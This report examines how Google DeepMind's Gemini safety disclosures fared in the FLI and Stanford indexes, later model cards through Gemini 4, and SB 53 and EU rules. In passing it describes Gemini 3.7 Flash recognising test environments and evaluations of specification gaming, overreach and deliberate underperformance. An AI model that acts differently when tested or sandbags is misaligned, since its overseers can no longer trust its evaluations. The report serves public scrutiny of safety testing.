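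Seven AI researchers and governance specialists then read the evidence. Each graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. The reviewers graded against fixed standards. In risk assessment, for example, a B meant robust assessments with limited external review, while a C meant partial assessments with little external input.

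A C covers scores from 2.0 up to 2.3, and a C+ from 2.3 up to 2.7, so a small change in score can change a company's grade. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

### Google's results

In summer 2025 Google DeepMind scored 1.76, a C-. The table compares the next two editions.

| Area | Google, winter 2025 | OpenAI, winter 2025 | Anthropic, winter 2025 | Google, summer 2026 | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Anthropic, summer 2026 |
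|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C (2.08) | C+ (2.31) | C+ (2.67) | C (2.01) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | B | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Information sharing | C | B | A- | B- | B- | B+ |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Current harms | C | C- | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Governance and accountability | C- | C+ | B- | C- | C | B |
| Existential safety | D | D | D | D | D+ | D+ |

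The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) appeared in December, but the institute stopped gathering evidence on 8 November, too early to include Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's flagship model when the institute gathered evidence for both 2025 editions. That winter, the institute credited Google with improving by answering the questionnaire and sharing details about its whistleblowing policy.

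In summer 2026, Google's risk assessment grade matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but only because theirs had both fallen from a B. The institute still places Google slightly behind them in its commentary because Google's model cards are less detailed.

Google's overall score slipped even though its grade for information sharing rose from a C to a B-. That rise was worth at least 0.4 points, so its scores in the other five areas must have fallen by a total of about 0.8 points or more. Of those five areas, only safety frameworks received a lower letter grade. The reviewers complained that Google had effectively abandoned its framework's earlier commitments to pause. They also found it unclear who at Google could halt a release without senior executives' agreement, which the FSF report for Gemini 3 Pro had also left unclear.

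### What the 2026 reviewers saw of the Gemini 3 Pro report

The 2026 edition judged Google on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro. Google's model card for 3.1 Pro refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro FSF report for details of the tests, so the institute's staff used both documents. Much of what they told the reviewers about Google's methods came from the older report. The C+ for risk assessment is therefore the closest there is to a grade for that report, although nobody outside the panel can tell how much the report affected it.

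The institute compared how companies tried to bring out their models' full abilities, which testers call elicitation. Google had let its model reason for longer, given it tools and questioned it over several turns. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had also tested versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, but the institute lists no such tests for Google. This is a weakness, and it had also limited Google's outside testers. However, Google had tested more for manipulation than OpenAI, for which the institute found no such tests.

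The institute also checked whether each company had tested the version it released. It found that Anthropic and OpenAI had done so for weapons tests. It recorded that Google had changed its model after those tests but had described all the changes. That finding would be too favorable if applied to the Gemini 3 Pro report, where Google did not say what it had changed after testing.

The institute listed Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers, with up to three weeks of continuous access. According to the commentary, payment from developers, including Google, limits testers' independence, and in the winter the institute had advised Google not to hand-pick and pay its testers. This objection seems too strict, because someone has to pay for the work. By the institute's own summary, a new Illinois law on AI audits lets a developer pay an auditor if the payment does not depend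 on the result, and Google says its payments do not. Google's final say over the published summaries is a more serious limit on the testers' independence.

All nine companies shared two of the gaps. The institute found no company that had commissioned independent experts to verify its own dangerous-capability tests or had run a controlled trial of uplift with the model under review. It mentioned Panoplia's laboratory trial but treated it as earlier work because the participants had used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

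### Information sharing and the Seoul commitments

Google's better grade for information sharing might look like credit for publishing its safety documents on launch day. But none of the ten indicators in that area covers model cards, safety reports or when a company publishes them. They cover:

- whether the company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a specification of how the model should behave;
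- whether it has reported under the G7 process and signed the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments;
- whether it answered the institute's questionnaire and endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely;
- how it reports serious incidents, how its leaders talk about extreme risks, and how it lobbies on AI safety laws.

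Google did well on the G7 report, the two sets of commitments and the questionnaire, but it published neither its system prompts nor a behaviour specification. The institute does not explain why Google's grade rose. Its commentary mostly contrasts Hassabis's public warnings about AI with Google's resistance to regulation. The reviewers were free to weigh the evidence as they liked, so they may have considered the launch documents, but the published reasons contain no evidence of this.

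Timing comes up only in the evidence on risk assessment, where the institute quotes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model. The institute gave reviewers these laws as background and told them the laws were not a marking scheme.

In a very short entry on the Seoul commitments, the institute records that Google signed them, published a safety framework and is still putting it into practice, while Anthropic and Meta have "substantially implemented" theirs. The institute did not assess paragraphs VII and VIII, the pledges on public transparency and outside involvement that were central to the parliamentarians' complaint. So a company could publish its test results months late, or never name an outside tester, and still get the same entry as Google.

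### How much depends on the reviewers

Small changes in these scores mean little. Two of the eight reviewers from the winter edition did not return in 2026, and one new reviewer joined. If four people grade an area and one of them gives Google a C where a predecessor would have given a B, the score for that area falls by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. Two such differences would be enough to explain Google's fall from 2.08 to 2.01. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

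Anthropic's lead over Google is much larger, at 0.65 points, and it was also wide in the winter, so a couple of unusual grades could not explain it.

The institute's views affect what it measures. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern its own initiatives, including the superintelligence statement it organised. No senior leader at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had signed the statement, so that indicator did little to separate the top three. Companies score better on the lobbying indicator if they support the kind of regulation the institute wants. That is defensible in an index of responsible behaviour, but it means the "information sharing" grade partly measures a company's political positions.

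Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation. In statements that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, David Krueger called companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous", and Stuart Russell accused them of planning to release systems even when that is demonstrably unsafe. Such strong views probably lower all the companies' grades more than they change their ranking.

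The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so outsiders can look for mistakes and omissions. But it acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. If Google's account of a test were too favourable, the grade would probably be too high.

### Stanford's transparency index

The Stanford-led index measures disclosure much more narrowly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator it satisfied. The points depend on what a company reveals, not on how safe its model is, so a developer could earn the point for publishing its test results in full even if those results were alarming.

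Google scored 41 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, almost exactly the average of 40.69. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer, AI21 Labs and Anthropic. Google had lost six points since 2024, compared with 14 for OpenAI and 29 for Meta. The researchers had rewritten the indicators since then, and the project's home page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2025), says they also raised the bar for several of them. Google's lower score therefore does not necessarily mean it had become more secretive.

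The researchers judged Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro and finished scoring before October 2025, so this result, too, does not cover Gemini 3 Pro. It is still useful because Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives the reason for each point. Google earned one of the five points for disclosure about risks.

| What a company had to disclose | Google's points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The risks it considered | 1 | Google listed six kinds of harmful content and four severe risks |
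| Precise test results for most of those risks | 0 | It gave results for the four severe risks, but only broad figures for harmful content |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 0 | It did not publish them |
| Who tested the model before release, and on what terms | 0 | It described the testers but did not name them |
| How many outside parties it hired to assess risks | 0 | It declined to give numbers |

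Google would probably have earned no more of these points for Gemini 3 Pro. It named some outside testers this time but did not give their number or terms, and it again gave only broad results for harmful content. The new card might have earned a different point, for listing the ways Google acquires training data. The researchers had refused that point for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google introduced its list with "for example", so readers could not tell whether it was complete. They wanted companies to say which of six methods they used, including web crawling, licensing and synthetic data. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists six sources that closely match those methods.

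The researchers gave Google a point for disclosing its risk thresholds because it had published its Critical Capability Levels. That looks generous, since Google keeps several of its alert thresholds secret, including the one for CBRN weapons.

Google does not seem to have lost a point for risk testing over the late publication of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results. The second indicator in the table requires a company to publish its results at the time of release, but the researchers gave Google a zero because figures were missing, and did not mention the delay. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), does mention the late model card and technical report, and the scrutiny from British lawmakers that followed.

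Most of the 100 points have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Thirty-four concern the data, computing power, labour and other resources behind a model, and Google earned eight of them. It often explained why it withheld information, arguing that details of its training data could help attackers corrupt a model and that figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets. These are serious arguments, but they are weaker for the names of outside testers, some of which Google later published.

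The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the assessment. Wan and colleagues found that companies did considerably better if they wrote their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve them. Google wrote its own report. The researchers compiled Anthropic's from public information because Anthropic did not write one, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and Anthropic still scored higher than Google. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had settled all the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

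### Other ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, rates companies' safety frameworks but not their reports on individual models. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two about Google's framework would be weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations. Stein-Perlman, who had doubted that the timing of Google's spring report mattered much, ran two websites that came closer to judging documents like those published with Gemini 3 Pro. AI Lab Watch assessed companies' efforts to prevent catastrophe, and AI Safety Claims examined what companies said about their models' safety. According to the institute's 2026 edition, both sites were last updated in September 2025, two months before Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

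## December 2025 to late 2026: safety documents for later Gemini models

Google kept publishing model cards after November 2025, but the amount of detail on severe risks varied. In February 2026 it upgraded Deep Think without publishing any safety results, then gave only a short summary of its tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro. By August it was publishing separate reports again, and the one for Gemini 4 Argon in October was more than 90 pages long. By then, laws in California and the European Union had made some of this previously voluntary reporting compulsory.

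### The record for each release

Google lists 17 cards for Gemini models dated from 17 December 2025 to 5 November 2026, including cards for image and audio models. The list gives the date of each card's latest update, so a card may have first appeared earlier. For example, Google dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, ten weeks after it first came out.

The table covers the main releases. Empty cells are points that remain unconfirmed.

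| Model | Release | Card's date on Google's list | Separate report on severe risks | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | No, relied on Gemini 3 Pro's | None named |
| Deep Think upgrade | February 2026 | No card of its own | No | None named |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | No, referred to Gemini 3 Pro's | None named |
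| Gemini 3.5 Flash | | 19 May 2026 | None listed in July 2026 | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | | 21 July 2026 | | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | Yes | None named in the card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September 2026, general release 13 October | 13 October 2026 | Yes | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Announced 28 October 2026, general release 10 November | | | |

Google began routinely publishing model cards on launch day, a lasting improvement on the spring of 2025. Separate reports took longer, and in July 2026 Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only one, for Gemini 3 Pro.

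### When a new version needs new tests

Google does not repeat all its severe-risk tests for every version of a model. Google DeepMind explains the rule most fully in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), from April 2026. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external deployment. A later version gets another one only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It has meaningful new capabilities, or its performance has materially increased.
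2. Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

To check the first condition, Google looks at features such as the new version's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run a lighter set of the early warning tests. It compares the new version with the last one it assessed in full, so that small improvements don't add up unnoticed. If three updates in a row each add four points to a benchmark score, and the first two weren't assessed in full, Google should judge the third on the total gain of 12 points.

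The rule saves scarce expert time. Its weak point is the second condition, which lets Google skip a full assessment of a much better model if Google is confident its earlier reasoning still holds. General benchmarks could also miss an improvement in one dangerous skill.

Google had already used similar reasoning in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reported no new severe-risk tests. Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL), so Google relied on the larger model's results. This argument is sound for what a model can do, but it would not work for how a model behaves, and Google did rerun its everyday safety tests. Unjustified refusals, for instance, were 10.4 points lower than with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

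The rule therefore explains why the Gemini 3 Flash card contains little about severe risks, since Google had no new results to report. But the rule governs when Google tests a model, not how much it publishes afterwards, so it cannot justify the short account of the tests Google did run on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The Deep Think upgrade

Google upgraded Deep Think shortly before it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new version scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 41.0% in November. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan could use it immediately, and Google invited selected researchers and companies to try it through its developer service.

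Google published no safety results with it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card, according to Zvi. Calvin argued that companies have bad incentives if disclosing risks brings scrutiny and disclosing nothing does not. Google corrected an initial statement and then said that the framework did not require anything for this upgrade. It added that it had run extra safety tests and would share them soon. Zvi called both Google's argument and the delay unacceptable.

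Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were overlooking how heavily a model's abilities now depend on the computation a user pays for. He argued that anyone willing to build the right software around an existing model could already go well beyond Deep Think. He proposed that developers measure what a model can do for a given sum, such as $1,000, when they first release it. On this view, a setting that only lets users spend more on computation would change little.

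Zvi replied that Google would need to test Deep Think separately if its software was much better than what outsiders could build, and that otherwise Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with similar software in November. He added that making such a system easy to buy also matters, because working out how to spend the money well is a large part of the cost.

Brown's proposal is good, but it turned out to be a poor defence of this release. The upgrade ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that Google had not yet announced, whereas he and Zvi had assumed it was a better way of running Gemini 3 Pro. Paying subscribers were therefore using a new model before Google had published anything about its risks.

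Google's position is also hard to reconcile with its next document, the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. There, Google says it followed "FSF protocols" when it ran a full evaluation focused on Deep Think. This may have been a scheduled test, since Google tests both on a schedule and after a large jump in ability. Either way, Google had chosen to fully test a system for which it had just said the framework required nothing.

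### The Gemini 3.1 Pro card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has nine numbered pages. Ten of its sections, including training data, known limitations, safety policies, and risks and mitigations, only refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Much of this is reasonable because the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro. It is less helpful for limitations, because readers cannot tell whether Google checked that the old ones still applied.

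The everyday safety results barely changed. Policy violations rose by 0.10 points in text and 0.11 points across languages, and fell by 0.33 points for images. Google still repeated its claim that the new model "outperforms" the old one on safety and tone. Zvi called the numbers a wash, which is more accurate. The table compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro, but a footnote gives the baseline for tone as Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently because Google copied the footnote from an earlier card.

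The severe-risk results take up a single table. Google concluded that the model was below every CCL and, as before, had reached the alert threshold only for cyberattacks. Zvi was glad that Google had run the tests and thought the summary was much better than nothing, but he still considered it "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be the most capable in the world, and a very poor precedent.

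His complaint is fair overall, though he overstated parts of it. He wrote that the model had reached several alert thresholds, but it had reached only one. He also said Google gave no details on AI research and misalignment, but Google gave an average score, the running times on one problem, and the names of three awareness tests that the model passed almost every time.

Google leaves out more in other areas. It says the model's hacking abilities had increased but gives no score. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's main benchmark, so readers would want to know whether the new model had completed any of the harder simulated attacks. Google also gives no scores for biology or chemistry and does not mention outside testers. For more detail, it refers readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, where Google DeepMind describes the methods but could not have included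 results for a model that came out three months later.

One cyber result does bear on Brown's argument. When Google accounted for the cost of computation, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with a great deal of computation, Deep Think did not appear more capable of cyberattacks. This suggests that the February upgrade added no cyber danger beyond that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but subscribers had to trust Google on that until the card appeared.

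### What version 3.1 of the framework changed

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026, and its disclosure section still doesn't require a public report on any model.

The revision affects reporting indirectly, because a card that follows the framework's structure now has to include a verdict on each of the new Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for CBRN weapons and for stealth and situational awareness. TCLs give readers an earlier signal than CCLs. Google also added a glossary and a list of changes between versions, so readers can find the main changes without comparing the two documents line by line.

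Another change is that Google will periodically assess the danger from its own use of a model, including high-risk uses such as automating AI research, once the model reaches the TCL for stealth and awareness. This responds to a concern Stein-Perlman had raised about the parliamentarians' campaign, that much of the risk arises before a public launch. But Google does not promise to publish the assessments.

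Version 3.1 also lets Google skip the full assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk. This exception is sensible for outside testing, which has to start before the assessment is complete, but it means that external deployment no longer always triggers the tests. The exception became more relevant in the autumn, when Google began releasing its strongest models to selected groups first.

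Google raised the recommended protection against theft for models at the weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs. The new standard adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

### Gemini 3.7 Flash and the return of the weapons alert

The results for a smaller model in August were more alarming than those for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for both cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had also reached the CBRN alert threshold, but that was before Google rewrote the CCL.

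In the weapons tests, experts found a modest improvement over what they could learn from the web. Some of them obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios that Google tested. Google judged that the model had not reached the CCL because the average scores were modest and experts had to steer it towards certain details. An attacker without their expertise would presumably not know which details to pursue.

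Google does not explain in the card how the model could come close enough to the higher weapons level to set off an alert without reaching the lower one, the TCL. It says it can rule out the TCL because the model lacks the depth "necessary to complete priority harm journeys". In the next row, it says that some experts got what they needed for the full journey in both scenarios. Google may have used different scenarios for the two levels, or given more weight to what a typical attacker could do.

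Gemini 3.7 Flash was also better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at situational awareness. Google says the model could recognise a testing environment but could not get around its restrictions. The model stayed below the TCL for stealth and awareness, but its good behaviour in tests is less informative because it can recognise them.

The card is clearer than its predecessors. Google states the everyday results in percentage points and marks whether a higher or lower figure is better, two things that were unclear in the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google still doesn't publish the underlying rates. The card also links to a separate, full FSF report. Six months earlier, in February, Google had only summarised the tests of a more expensive flagship model.

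The model's card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for training data, architecture, acceptable uses and safety policies. This avoids some repetition, but a business that wants to understand one model may have to read several cards.

### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Ginzburg (2026) reported in the ynet article *Google unveils a new AI model, but is in no hurry to release it to the public* that only security experts and chosen partners would have access at first. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that the model was available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

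Google's safety documents accompanied the second step. Its list of cards dates the Argon card 13 October, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, set out the company's approach on the same day. The longest document is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its scope is much wider than that of the Gemini 3 Pro report, and several of its sections deal with subjects on which critics had found Google's earlier documents thin:

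- **Safeguards.** Eight pages cover how much misuse the safeguards catch and how well they withstand jailbreaks, with separate treatment of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological harm. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had described its safeguards without measuring them.
- **Google's own research.** Google now assesses whether AI is speeding up its work, which it had not done in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of the work and people remained involved.
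- **Alignment.** A separate assessment covers cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", in which a model satisfies the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Zvi had objected that Google's misalignment section for Gemini 3 Pro tested only abilities.
- **Outside testing.** The weapons, cyber and manipulation chapters each have a section on independent testing.
- **Evaluation awareness.** The weapons chapter considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed in them.

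The manipulation assessment alone takes up about 11 pages. This is a big change from the single table for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the direction Google's critics had asked for. The new title resembles the term "Safety and Security Model Report" in the EU's code of practice. That may be a coincidence, but a company that has to write a long report for a regulator can publish much of the same material with little extra work.

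Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in the same two steps. It announced the model on 28 October and described it as its strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a prominent index, but that only cyber defenders could use it at first. Google made it generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

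Early coverage of both models concentrated on this restricted access. Each model's general release came 13 days after its announcement. Giving defenders early access is a real safety measure because they can look for weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. It also revives the question of which release should trigger publication of the safety documents. The parliamentarians had asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed. A model that only selected defenders can use is not publicly accessible, so publishing Argon's documents at the general release was consistent with their request. California's law uses a different threshold for publication.

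### California's SB 53 and the EU rules

California and EU laws now impose duties that overlap with Google's voluntary promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that could pose "systemic risk". Companies can use its Code of Practice, which Google signed in summer 2025, to show that they comply.

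| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 for new models, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Google must publish | A safety framework, and a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | A summary of training data and, where needed to assess or reduce risk, a summary of the safety report |
| Google must send to regulators | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | Its full safety framework, a full safety report on each model, and reports of serious incidents |
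| Deadline for the launch report | Before or at deployment | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires the public report to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report can be part of a model card. The law covers help with CBRN weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. It does not list manipulation of the kind Google tests for. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) counts SB 53 among the recent legal frameworks relevant to loss of control.

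Gemini 3 Pro came out six weeks before SB 53 took effect. Its documents would probably have met the law's main requirements, because Google published them at launch, summarised its results in each area and described what outsiders had tested. The law requires only summaries, so most of the figures that Zvi said were missing would have remained optional. The law mainly improves on the Seoul commitments by setting a deadline. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to be covered, Google could not lawfully have waited until five weeks after the model's release to publish its test results.

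The February releases complied less clearly with the law. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card appeared on time and summarised the results, but left out the role of outside evaluators. Google had published no results for the Deep Think upgrade when subscribers got it. Whether either release fell short depends on whether it counted as a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, a phrase the law does not define. Google could argue that both were versions of Gemini 3 Pro, but that argument is weaker for a model that Google chose to evaluate in full.

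Calvin's objection to the Deep Think release comes closest to a complaint that Google broke SB 53. He knew the law well because Encode had sponsored it, but he did not accuse Google of breaking it in the message Zvi quotes. Only California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under the law.

SB 53 also defines deployment more broadly than the parliamentarians did. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Early access for cyber defenders appears to count, because a company that searches for holes in its own software with Argon is using the model. If so, Google's report was due when the first defenders got the model, which may have been up to 13 days before the general release.

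The EU rules require more disclosure, but mostly not to the public. They applied to Gemini 3 Pro from its first day on the European market. Only models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Google had stated in the card that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modified version of an earlier model. Under the code, Google had to give the EU's AI Office a full account of the model's risks, its reasons for going ahead, and any available reports from outside evaluators. METR (2025) wrote a template framework for companies following the code, with sections on the contents of these reports, updates to them, and independent assessors.

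METR's template also covers "similarly safe or safer models", for which the code relaxes some duties. The EU rules can therefore also allow a shorter document for a weaker model, which resembles Google's reasoning about Gemini 3 Flash.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Google met the code's standard for Gemini 3 Pro, because its report to the AI Office is not public. The documents it did publish would probably pass as the public summary, which needs only high-level descriptions of results and safeguards, but they would not be enough for the separate summary of training data. The card's list of sources closely follows the categories in the European Commission's template, which may be why that section grew so much after May. But the card omits the names of the largest public datasets and the main websites from which Google collected material, both of which the template calls for.
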